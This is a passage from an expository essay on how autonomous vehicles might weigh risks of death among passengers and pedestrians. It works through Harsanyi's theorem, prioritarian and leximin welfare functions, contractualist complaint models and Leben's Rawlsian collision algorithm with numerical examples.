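The constant $W(1,0)$ is the passenger's weight, $a_1$. The same reasoning gives the pedestrian a weight $a_2$, so $W(x,y) = a_1x + a_2y$. Splitting off one person at a time extends the proof to more people.

The proof assumes that every combination of the two people's fates is possible, including one person's death combined with any given injury to the other. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because an ethical theory can consider merely imaginable cases. The original theorem also holds without it, although the weights may then not be unique.

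The comparison of the two tosses is more controversial. If $x$ and $y$ are both 1, the first toss decides whether both people live or both die, and the second decides which one of them dies. An egalitarian may prefer the first, because neither person ends up worse off than the other. Someone who thinks that two deaths are more than twice as bad as one will prefer the second. The ex ante Pareto principle rules out both preferences, because each person has the same prospects under either toss. Greaves therefore counts a belief in the intrinsic value of equality as a principled reason to reject the principle.

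### Where equal weights come from

If nothing matters to a person except whether she survives, her expected utility is $1 - p_i$, and maximising $W$ means minimising a weighted sum of the risks, $a_1p_1 + \dots + a_np_n$. The weights need not be equal. Suppose the passenger and the cyclist each have a weight of 1 and the pedestrian a weight of $w$. The weighted risk is $0.05 + 0.60w$ under option A and $0.40 + 0.35w$ under option B, so A is better if $w$ is below 1.4 and B is better if $w$ is above 1.4. C is worse than A for any positive $w$. A planner who gave the pedestrian a weight of 1.5, perhaps because pedestrians gain nothing from the car, would choose B without violating any of Harsanyi's assumptions.

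To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the impartiality condition from the previous section, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If the passenger's death is exactly as bad for her as the pedestrian's is for him, an outcome in which only she dies is as good as one in which only he dies, so $a_1 = a_2$. With equal weights, the sum favors the option with the fewest expected deaths, which is A with 0.65, compared with 0.75 for B and 0.85 for C.

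This step requires comparisons of well-being between people, which the theorem doesn't supply. Harsanyi held that anyone rational and impartial must act as if such comparisons were possible, even when the facts are insufficient to make them. Greaves accepts that, without a further assumption, the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Harsanyi had reached equal weights more directly in a 1953 paper, by imagining an observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. In the vehicle's case, an observer with a one-third chance of being each person would face a risk of death of about 0.22 under A, 0.25 under B and 0.28 under C. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people who did not know their own position would choose whatever was best for the worst off.

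### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen objected that the $u_i$ might not measure welfare, because they are derived from preferences over gambles, and a person can reasonably be cautious about gambling with her own welfare. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, and an injury halves her welfare from 1 to 0.5. Her utility then falls from 1 to about 0.71. A death reduces both total welfare and total utility by 1. Three injuries reduce total welfare by 1.5 but total utility by only about 0.88, so they are worse than a death if we add up welfare, but better under Harsanyi's formula. With a curve like this, the sum of utilities is a prioritarian rule, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. John Weymark later formalised the objection.

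Sen's objection makes no difference to the vehicle's table, where each person either dies or lives and every death counts the same. With only two levels, any scale that puts survival above death is a straight-line rescaling of any other that does. The objection applies once the harm profile includes injuries or people stand to lose different amounts of life.

Harsanyi replied that measuring welfare in some other way, while choosing policies by a sum of these utilities, would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", thinks this reply missed Sen's point but still offers a defence of Harsanyi. On this defence, before decision theory it was unsettled which of several quantities words such as "well-being" referred to. Similarly, a box that is "twice the size" of another could have twice the side length, surface area or volume. If "twice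 as well off" was equally unsettled, Harsanyi was proposing one way to make "well-being" precise, rather than confusing utility with a separate quantity of that name.

The philosopher John Broome also suggests defining amounts of well-being through gambles. His proposal rests on *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, which says that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is greater. An even chance of doubling her well-being or losing all of it would then be as good for her as keeping what she has. Broome admits that this seems implausible at first, but it is less so if nobody had a settled idea of "double" to begin with. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that the original criticism ignored, but he still does not think their proposal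 rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply to Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions, and conclude that the sum in the theorem is then a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. A sum of square roots, for example, could not represent the same ranking. A utilitarian ranks two people with 5 units of welfare each equally with one who has 10 and one who has none, but the sum of square roots is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Their reply answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but a prioritarian would reject the ranking it starts from.

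The debate over the word "welfare" matters less to someone programming a vehicle than its length might suggest. If a limp really has a utility of 0.95 for everyone and the weights are equal, the formula treats twenty limps as equal to one death, whatever the quantity being added is called. Sen objects that the 0.95 partly reflects how much risk people should take for their own sake. Whether the same attitude to risk should govern trade-offs between people depends on the ex ante Pareto principle, not on what "welfare" means.

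### Coin tosses and unanimous mistakes

The economist Peter Diamond accepted expected utility theory for individuals but objected in 1967 to applying it to the overall ranking. In the coin toss from the first section, the machine can pick the passenger to die or let a coin decide between her and the pedestrian. If the two deaths are equally bad, independence implies that an even chance of one or the other is no better than killing the passenger for certain. But many people think the coin is better because it gives the passenger a fair chance.

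A defender of Harsanyi can object that once the coin has landed against the passenger, the machine faces the original choice again, between her death and a new toss. If a toss was better than a certain victim before, it seems to be better now, so the machine would keep tossing and never act. The natural answer is that the passenger has already had her chance. But that answer makes the history of the decision part of the outcome, so "dies after a fair toss" and "dies because the machine picked her" are different outcomes. When outcomes are described this finely, Independence no longer implies that the toss has no value.

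This answer works only if unfair treatment makes somebody worse off. Otherwise two lotteries could give everyone the same prospects and still differ in value, which the ex ante Pareto principle rules out. Some people will think that an unfair choice wrongs the passenger without lowering her welfare, and for them Diamond's objection stands. Anyone who thinks the coin is strictly better should also be willing to accept a small increase in expected deaths for the sake of fairness. They might, for example, choose risks of (0.50, 0.51) over (1, 0).

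Philippe Mongin objects to the ex ante Pareto principle because of what he called spurious unanimity, in which people may agree on a policy only because they disagree about the facts. Suppose nobody knows whether a new steering rule favours passengers or pedestrians. If it favours passengers, it prevents three passenger deaths a year and causes five pedestrian deaths. If it favours pedestrians, the figures are reversed. Each group is 80% confident that the rule favours its own members, and so expects 1.4 fewer deaths a year among them ($0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 5$). Everyone therefore supports the rule, even though it will cause a net increase of two deaths a year whichever group is right.

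Greaves reports Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's diagnosis that people are sovereign over their tastes but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. The simplest reply is to calculate everyone's prospects with a single set of probabilities, as the theorem does when it compares given lotteries. In the example, passengers gain only if the probability that the rule favours them is above 0.625, and pedestrians gain only if it is below 0.375, so the two groups can no longer both gain. But the claim that everyone prefers an option then becomes the claim that it is better for everyone by the planner's estimates, which concerns people's interests rather than their consent.

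### Whether everyone gains from vehicles that minimise deaths

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin applied the idea of a unanimous gain to self-driving cars. Before a journey, nobody knows whether a death-minimising car will sacrifice her or save her. If her chance of being saved is greater, such cars are in her interest, even though they may kill her. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that this justifies a mandatory setting. Each owner would be safer if her own car put her first, whatever other cars did, but if every owner chose that setting, all would be worse off than under a common rule that minimised harm. Klampfer (2022), in *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi*, agrees that limiting what consumers may buy can solve this coordination problem. Surveys suggest that consumers would not freely choose harm-minimising cars.

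The simplest form of the argument doesn't require comparing one person's death with another's. Suppose rule U minimises deaths and is expected to cause 10 a year among 1,000,000 people, while rule S has each car protect its own occupants and is expected to cause 15. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 under U and 1.5 in 100,000 under S. U is better for everyone, so we can prefer it on the ex ante Pareto principle alone.

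Now suppose 200,000 of these people are pedestrians who never ride in the cars. They suffer 6 of the 10 deaths under U but 3 of the 15 under S.

| Group | Deaths under U | Deaths under S | Risk per 100,000 under U | Risk per 100,000 under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 pedestrians | 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 800,000 others | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

U still prevents five deaths, but it doubles the pedestrians' risk, so it is no longer better for everyone. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights still favours U, and would do so until a pedestrian's death counted more than about 2.7 times as much as anyone else's. But one can no longer defend U to the pedestrians by saying it is good for them, so this conclusion requires accepting the whole theorem, including impartiality.

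A planner could compromise by requiring that nobody be less safe than under S. A third rule with 3 pedestrian deaths and 9 others would meet that requirement, since it would be no worse than S for pedestrians and better for the other 800,000 people. But it would cause 12 deaths, two more than U. The European Commission's expert group recommended a similar requirement, with conventional driving as the baseline.

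How far interests diverge depends on how exposure is spread. If everyone spent the same share of the day on foot, the pedestrians in the table would be the same people as the others at different times, and U would be better for all of them. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects a more lasting division while self-driving and ordinary cars share the road, because the people in self-driving cars will mostly be richer. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people has strayed into a self-driving car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% risk of death.

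Cars that always protected their occupants would systematically shift danger onto bus passengers and people in older cars. Berkey thinks this is unfair and that no firm should be the first to sell such a car, although if one does, it is probably permissible for others to follow. A rule that minimises deaths would take an advantage away from the car's owner and benefit people who may never be able to afford such a car. Unanimity fails again, but the people who object are now the better off, which makes the failure look less serious. Berkey thinks conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists may call for a different distribution of risk.

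### When the better prospect involves killing someone

Even when a death-minimising rule improves everyone's prospects in advance, it may require a car to swerve into a bystander who was in no danger. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, accepts this, holding that one should act in everyone's expected interests even if doing so breaks a constraint on killing. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing only with her, and Hare argues that many such dealings can add up to dealing with a group.

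Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, uses a small version of Hare's case. Three people are each inside a closed suitcase, two on a trolley track and one on a footbridge above it. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop the trolley before it reached the other two. Each person's risk of death is 2/3 if nobody intervenes and 1/3 if someone pushes, so pushing is in everyone's interest. Many people nevertheless believe it is wrong to use somebody's body to stop a trolley.

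One compromise is to push only while the suitcases are closed, because the constraint protects people from sacrifices that bring them no gain, and here each person gains in expectation. Kowalczyk calls this "ex-ante deontology" and shows that it fails when the choice takes time. Suppose the lever is stiff, so one must push from noon until the trolley arrives, and everyone looks out of the suitcases by one o'clock. At noon pushing is better for everyone, so one starts. At one o'clock it is clearly worse for the person on the bridge, so one stops. The two on the track still die, and the third has been terrified for no benefit.

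Planning ahead solves this case, since someone who knows she will stop at one o'clock has no reason to start. But in a second case she can push at noon or at one, and if she pushes at noon, the two survivors spend an hour listening to the victim scream. Because she knows she would refuse to push at one, she pushes at noon, although pushing later would have been better for the survivors and no worse for the victim. Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up the constraint. Kieran Setiya concludes instead that since it is wrong to push when everyone knows who is where, people cannot be *required* to push when nobody knows.

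A car company is in a similar position. It chooses the software while everyone's place in a future crash is unknown, but the car acts after its sensors have detected a particular person on the pavement. Because the program is fixed, it avoids the wavering in Kowalczyk's first case. The bystander can still object that by the time the car swerved, swerving was no longer in her interest.

### Prospects depend on how one describes people

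That complaint raises a problem for the phrase "better for everyone". Suppose Ann and Bob are near a road, one on the crossing and the other on the pavement, and the car estimates that each is equally likely to be in either place. Braking gives the person on the crossing a 0.6 chance of death, and swerving gives the person on the pavement a 0.4 chance. Ann and Bob each face a risk of 0.3 if the car brakes and 0.2 if it swerves, so swerving is better for both. But if we describe the same two people by where they are standing, swerving is worse for the person on the pavement, whose risk rises from 0 to 0.4.

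Anna Mahtani, who introduced this puzzle to the debate, argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that the principle gives inconsistent results unless there is some restriction on how people are described. Her example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* is a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients. If the doctor gives the whole dose to the first to arrive, that patient has a well-being of 10 and the other has 0. If she splits it, each has 4. When she thinks of the patients as Alice and Belinda and does not know who came first, each has an expected well-being of 5 under "first come, first served", so both seem to gain from it. When she thinks of them as Ms Smith, who is already in the foyer, and Ms Jones, who is late, Ms Jones gets 0 instead of 4.

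Mahtani objects to choosing the morally relevant description because this would add a further moral judgement to a principle that was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects. She considers two other repairs. The first is to count an option as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under *some* set of descriptions, but this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. She prefers the second, which is to require that the option be better for everyone under *every* set of descriptions that the decision-maker knows to pick out each person exactly once.

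Her version is very demanding because she allows even contrived descriptions. In the equal-exposure example, consider "a person whom U would kill and S would spare or, if there is no such person, a person whose fate is the same under both". If there is any chance that U kills somebody whom S would have spared, U is worse for whoever fits this description. U is then not better for everyone in the required sense, even though every named individual has a lower risk under U.

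Kowalczyk is not very worried by the puzzle, for two reasons. It resembles a familiar one in the logic of knowledge and probably has a similar solution, and it does not affect versions of the principle that use objective chances instead of somebody's degrees of belief. In *Names that contain multitudes*, an article for policymakers, Mahtani (2024) more modestly recommends asking how else one could have described the people a policy affects and whether that would change the decision. For a vehicle, this would mean calculating risks by road position as well as by person, and the two calculations can easily give different results.

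### Complaints about risk

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, tries to justify taking risks without adding up harms across people. The theory is contractualist, so each person can object only on her own behalf. As Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Frick measures a person's complaint by a policy's expected harm to her, discounting each possible harm by how unlikely it is. One then chooses the policy that minimizes the strongest individual complaint.

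In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, every child expects 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second, so Frick chooses the second, although about a thousand children will die. A third vaccine would save 999,000 children unharmed but certainly not save the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify. Frick prefers even the first vaccine to this one, because each of those thousand children has a complaint against certain death.

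For the vehicles, this approach selects U if everyone is equally exposed, but S if pedestrians bear most of the deaths. In the second case, U adds 1.5 in 100,000 to each pedestrian's risk compared with S, while S adds 1 in 100,000 to each other person's risk compared with U. Each pedestrian therefore has a stronger complaint against U than anyone else has against S, so S is selected even though it leads to five more expected deaths. Between options A and B, the approach selects A, because B adds 0.30 to the passenger's risk and A adds 0.25 to the pedestrian's. The number of people who share the weaker complaint does not affect either result.

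Rüger objects that Frick's approach depends too much on whether anyone can identify the victims. Suppose that the third vaccine is sure to fail a thousand children, but a computer fault has destroyed the records of which ones. Every child's prospects are now the same as with the second vaccine, so the approach permits a policy that it forbade before the fault. In another case, a villain will either kill one hostage, whose glass box does not stop bullets, or permanently disfigure the other 25, reducing their welfare to 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected welfare is about 9.62 if the one in the weak box dies and 9.52 if the others are disfigured, so Frick's approach requires letting her die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, and recommends judging complaints by how people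 end up.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concerns compensation after harm has occurred. Contractualists who judge a practice by people's prospects have trouble explaining why society should compensate the victims of a beneficial but risky one. If a death-minimising rule was in a pedestrian's interest when the company installed it, and she is later killed, the only justification these contractualists can give her family is that the rule was in her interest at the time.

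## Sums, priority to the worst off and other ways to combine welfare

A person need not accept the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem if they reject one of its assumptions, for example because they think tossing a coin is fairer than picking a victim. They can still rank options with a *welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one number. The usual alternatives to the plain sum give extra weight to people who are badly off.

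Let $u_i$ be person $i$'s welfare under an option. In the vehicle example, this is the person's chance of survival, $1 - p_i$. The values for the passenger, pedestrian and cyclist, in that order, are (0.95, 0.40, 1.00) under A, (0.65, 0.65, 0.95) under B and (0.95, 0.30, 0.90) under C.

### The formulas and the axioms behind them

The utilitarian rule adds up welfare as it stands, $u_1 + \dots + u_n$. A *prioritarian rule* transforms each person's welfare first, using a function $g$ that rises more and more slowly, and then adds up the results. The best-known family of such functions comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure income inequality:

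$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i), \qquad g(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^{1-\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon} & \text{if } \epsilon \ge 0,\ \epsilon \ne 1 \\[2mm] \ln u & \text{if } \epsilon = 1 \end{cases}$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the degree of priority. At 0, the formula is the plain sum of welfare. At 0.5, it ranks options by the sum of the square roots of each person's welfare, so a small gain to one person counts about 1.4 times as much as the same gain to someone with twice the welfare. That ratio rises to 2 when $\epsilon$ is 1 and to 4 when $\epsilon$ is 2.

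The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's welfare together, $u_1 \times \dots \times u_n$. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this rule ranks options the same way as Atkinson's formula with $\epsilon = 1$. *Leximin* chooses the option that is best for the worst-off person, breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, and so on. Atkinson's formula approaches leximin as $\epsilon$ grows without limit.

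Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a paper on machine learning, list the axioms that lead to this family:

- *Monotonicity*: an option that is better for everyone ranks higher.
- *Symmetry*: it makes no difference who has which level of welfare.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: people who are equally well off under both options make no difference to the ranking.
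- *Independence of common scale*: multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

With three or more people, the first three axioms and continuity imply that the welfare function is a sum of separate terms, one for each person. The fourth axiom restricts these terms to powers and logarithms. The *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* excludes the powers that favour the better off. It requires that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one be an improvement, as long as the first stays better off. The plain sum also fails this test, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

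Leximin satisfies everything on the list except continuity. It ranks (0.40, 1.00) above (0.40, 0.40) but below (0.401, 0.401), so a gain of 0.001 for the worse-off person outweighs a loss of 0.599 for the other. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Leximin ranks the first higher because the second gives one person 0.02 less, even though it gives the other four more. Heidari and colleagues think the second is clearly better, and their own measures, which use values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, also rank it higher.

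The rules also differ in how much comparison between people's welfare they require. Adding a constant to one person's welfare under every option never changes the ranking by the sum, so the sum requires comparing only gains and losses. Multiplying one person's welfare by a positive constant never changes the ranking by the Nash product, so the product doesn't require a common unit. It does require a zero for each person, and if death is set at zero, the product is zero whenever somebody is certain to die. In the six-person trolley case, it is zero whether one person dies or five do. It is also zero for both (0, 1) and (0, 0), although the first dominates the second.

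*Maximin* ranks options only by how the worst-off person fares and has no way to break ties, so it also fails the Pareto test. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, compares search systems by how well they serve each user. If one system scores (1, 0.9, 0.1) and another (1, 0.8, 0.1), the first is better for the second user and worse for nobody, but maximin ranks them equally because both minimums are 0.1. Such ties can be common. In one set of systems Diaz examined, 83% were tied on their worst result. If every collision were certain to kill someone, maximin would rank one death and five deaths equally. Leximin would discard one death from each side and then prefer the option with fewer.

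### The vehicle's three options

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of survival chances | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.15 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 2.607 | 2.587 | 2.471 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.968 | −0.913 | −1.361 | B |
| Leximin (lowest chance) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 | B |

The first row gives the same ranking as expected deaths. Every rule in the table ranks C below A, which dominates it.

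Two of the axioms simplify the choice between A and B. The passenger has a 0.95 chance of survival under A, and the cyclist has the same chance under B. By symmetry it doesn't matter which person has that chance, and by independence we can leave out whoever has it. That leaves a choice between (0.40, 1.00) and (0.65, 0.65).

Atkinson's method finds the equal level that would be just as good as an unequal pair like the first. This level is 0.70 for the plain sum, about 0.67 for square roots and about 0.63 for logarithms. A is better when the level is above 0.65, which is true when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.74. The vehicle's choice therefore depends on $\epsilon$, and the axioms don't determine its value. A planner who chose B in a thousand such situations would cause about a hundred more deaths on average than one who chose A.

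### Priority to poor prospects or to poor outcomes

These calculations are ex ante, because they treat a person with a low chance of survival as badly off. An ex post prioritarian considers each possible outcome, transforms the welfare that each person ends up with, and then takes the expected total. Suppose that nothing matters except who lives, and that every death counts alike. Each person ends up with welfare 1 or 0, so the expected total for an option $a$ is

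$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-p_i)\,g(1) + p_i\,g(0)\big] = n\,g(1) - \big[g(1)-g(0)\big]\,D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the number of expected deaths. As with Sen's objection, the transformation doesn't affect the ranking when there are only two levels of welfare. It changes only the gap between them, so the ex post prioritarian chooses A, which has the fewest expected deaths. (Logarithms require a value above zero for death, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any risk of death would then be infinitely bad.)

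Priority makes a difference again if some deaths leave people worse off than others. Suppose the passenger and the cyclist are 40, the pedestrian is 25, and each would otherwise live to 80. If welfare is the length of a person's whole life, A loses 35 expected years and B loses 35.25, so the sum still favours A. The sum of square roots favours B because it gives more weight to the pedestrian, who would have the shortest life if killed.

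Which version is better depends on whether a risk is bad for someone who survives it. If the pedestrian lives, he is as well off as the cyclist, so an ex post prioritarian sees no reason to have favoured him. The ex ante prioritarian can answer that the choice has to be justified to him before anyone knows whether he will live, when his prospects are the worst. But this answer depends on not knowing who will die. If the vehicle could foresee who would die under each option, every chance of survival would be 0 or 1, and an ex ante prioritarian who added up the square roots of those chances would count survivors too.

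The ex post approach can favour an option that gives everyone worse prospects. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) shows this for an ex post version of maximin. One policy has an even chance of giving Alice 5 and Bob 1 or the reverse, while the other gives each of them 2 for certain. The rule selects the second because the worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1, although Alice and Bob would each expect 3 from the first.

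Milder priority can lead to the same conflict. Suppose that a vehicle must either toss a coin to decide which of two people dies or leave both with an injury that reduces their welfare to 0.4. The toss gives each person an expected welfare of 0.5, which is higher than 0.4. But the ex post sum of square roots is 1 for the toss and about 1.26 for the injuries, so it ranks the injuries higher. Many people would agree with that ranking because the toss is certain to kill someone, and their agreement suggests that the ex ante Pareto principle may be the one that should be rejected.

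### Options that no set of weights selects

A planner could instead leave each person's welfare $u_i$ untransformed, multiply it by a fixed weight $w_i$, and maximise the sum $w_1u_1 + \dots + w_nu_n$. If every weight is positive, the chosen option is Pareto efficient, because any option that was better for someone and worse for no one would have a higher total.

An option can be Pareto efficient without maximizing any weighted sum of welfare. Suppose that two people have survival chances of (1, 0) under the first option, (0, 1) under the second and (0.4, 0.4) under the third. All three are efficient. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so no weights make the third option's total the highest. A vehicle planner that adds up weighted risks would therefore never choose the third option, although leximin and the sum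 of square roots both would.

This is less of a loss if the machine may randomise. A coin toss between the first two options gives each person a survival chance of 0.5, which is better for both than the third option's 0.4. Once we include such mixtures, the third option is no longer efficient, and every option that remains efficient maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. One might still prefer the third option because it may allow both people to survive, whereas with the toss one of them always dies, but we cannot express that preference using only each person's survival chance.

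### Leben's collision algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed applying maximin to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance of survival is highest. If manoeuvres tie, it ignores the tied values and compares the rest, and if nothing separates the options, it chooses at random. Leben defends this rule with Rawls's thought experiment about people who do not know their own position.

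Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows down, the passenger has a 0.99 chance of survival and each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance and each pedestrian has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm maximizes the lowest chance of survival, which is 0.05 for slowing down and 0.01 for swerving, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians.

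Expected deaths are 3.81 if the car slows down and 1.03 if it swerves. The algorithm accepts almost three more expected deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05. If those two chances changed places, it would swerve, although expected deaths would hardly change. This happens because maximin gives extreme priority to the worst off. The Nash product favours swerving in both versions, and Atkinson's formula favours slowing down in the original case only if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.8.

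Some complain that this result is counterintuitive. Leben replied that people who really did not know who they would be might find it less so, and that any moral rule, followed consistently, leads to some counterintuitive results. The second point is probably true, but it doesn't help us choose between rules, since some results are much harder to accept than others.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, questions whether Rawls's theory can be applied to chances of survival. The theory distributes primary goods, which are things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and liberty. Survival is a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a *probability* of survival is. The people in Leben's thought experiment are therefore choosing between gambles, and Keeling argues from the axioms of expected utility theory. A maximin chooser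 violates one of these axioms, continuity, by refusing to risk a worse outcome, however small the chance.

In the car example, somebody with an equal chance of being any of the five people has an overall chance of survival of about 0.24 if the car slows down and 0.79 if it swerves. A follower of Rawls would not allow this calculation, because it assigns a probability to being each person. According to Gustafsson, however, Rawls excluded only probabilities of that kind and allowed those with an objective basis, such as crash statistics. Leben's algorithm fits this reading, since it uses each person's risk but not the chance of being that person. The algorithm still needs an argument that people who know so little about their position should choose so cautiously.

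Keeling also notes that leximin would save the greater number when a car with complete information must choose between one life and many. Under Leben's original rule for ties, the car would instead choose at random in the trolley case, because the rule removes all five deaths from one side and the single death from the other, which leaves the options equal.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) abandoned this rule after finding that it could violate the Pareto test. Between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), the rule removes every 1 and leaves only 2s on both sides, so it treats the options as equal even though the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leben now uses leximin, which removes one tied value at a time and so also saves the five in the trolley case. The car still slows down, because 0.05 and 0.01 are not tied. Under leximin, the number of people affected matters only when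 the harms are exactly equal, and real estimates of risk rarely are.

Another objection is that leximin can put people at greater risk for protecting themselves. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, leximin directs it towards the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so does maximising the sum of survival chances. Leben replies that such choices are too rare to discourage anyone from wearing a helmet, which seems right. Leben also answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the program does not aim at anyone and is only meant to protect the person who would be worst off. But the rider with the helmet could accept that nobody was aiming at her and still object that she bears the risk because she was careful.

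Leben expects a utilitarian car to have fewer collisions in total and suggests that a leximin car might have fewer fatal ones. If both use the same accurate estimates in the same situations, the leximin car cannot cause fewer deaths on average than a car that minimises expected deaths. The leximin car could have fewer fatal crashes only if those crashes killed more people on average.

### Priority that depends on how well everyone is doing

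Under independence of common scale, the degree of priority given to the worst off stays the same whether total welfare is high or low. Medical practice seems to work differently, since hospitals often treat the sickest first in normal times but in a disaster favour those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) develops a criterion that becomes more utilitarian as total welfare falls.

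Switching rules at a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose there is one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.1 and 0.5. The ventilator doubles either patient's chance. The stronger patient gets it under the utilitarian rule, for an average of 0.55, and the weaker one gets it under maximin, for a minimum of 0.2. Suppose also that the hospital uses the utilitarian rule if welfare is below 0.4 and maximin otherwise. If it applies the utilitarian rule, welfare is 0.55, so it should have used maximin. If it applies maximin, welfare is 0.2, so it should have used the utilitarian rule.

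Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the change gradual and requiring the level of welfare to agree with the rule that produces it. If $\bar{u}$ is average welfare and $u_{\min}$ is the welfare of the worst-off person, total welfare is the number $v$ that satisfies

$$v = \big(1-\rho(v)\big)\,\bar{u} + \rho(v)\,u_{\min}$$

The weight on the worst-off person, $\rho(v)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $v$ does. Because $v$ is on both sides, it is a *fixed point*, a value that the formula returns unchanged. In the simplest case, $\rho(v) = v$, solving for $v$ gives

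$$v = \frac{\bar{u}}{1+\bar{u}-u_{\min}}$$

Suppose a hospital has 50 ventilators for 100 patients, some frail and some strong, with the same survival chances as the two patients above. It can treat either the frail or the strong patients first.

| Frail patients | Treated first | Average survival | Lowest chance | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | frail | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.456 |
| 10 | strong | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
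| 30 | frail | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.389 |
| 30 | strong | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.412 |

With 10 frail patients, the criterion favours treating them first, although this saves four fewer expected lives. With 30, treating them first would save twelve fewer, and the criterion favours treating the strong first. The preferred policy changes at about 19 frail patients. If there are more frail patients than ventilators, treating the strong first is always better, because some frail patient will go without a ventilator under either policy, so the lowest chance of survival is 0.10 in both cases.

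The table alone doesn't show that priority has to vary with total welfare. A planner who always put a weight of 0.4 on the worst off and 0.6 on the average would make the same two choices, because favouring the frail loses more lives in the second case. The criterion differs from such a planner when everyone's chances fall in proportion. If all the survival chances in the first case were halved, the criterion would switch to treating the strong first, but neither the fixed-weight planner nor any rule in Atkinson's family would.

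The result is similar for the vehicle's options. The criterion gives about 0.57 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.51 for C, so it selects B. It would select A only if everyone's chance of survival were less than about 16% of its value in the example.

This flexibility requires giving up the independence of unconcerned agents. The ventilator goes to the stronger of the two patients above if they are alone in the ward, but to the weaker one if the ward also contains three people who are certain to survive, although nothing has changed for either patient. Echenique and colleagues could reply that crisis standards are meant to depend on the condition of the whole community. A patient who loses the ventilator because her neighbours are ill might still ask why their condition should affect her claim against one other person.

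It is also unclear whether priority to the worse off should always fall in bad times. Echenique and colleagues give an example with two incomes in which the opposite seems right. A person may prefer \$50,000 each to \$95,000 and \$25,000, because the second distribution leaves someone close to poverty, and yet prefer \$190,000 and \$50,000 to \$100,000 each. Concern for the worse off then decreases as people get richer. Echenique and colleagues provide axioms for both patterns, but their theorems do not settle which one a machine should follow.

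### Checking a plan against every alternative

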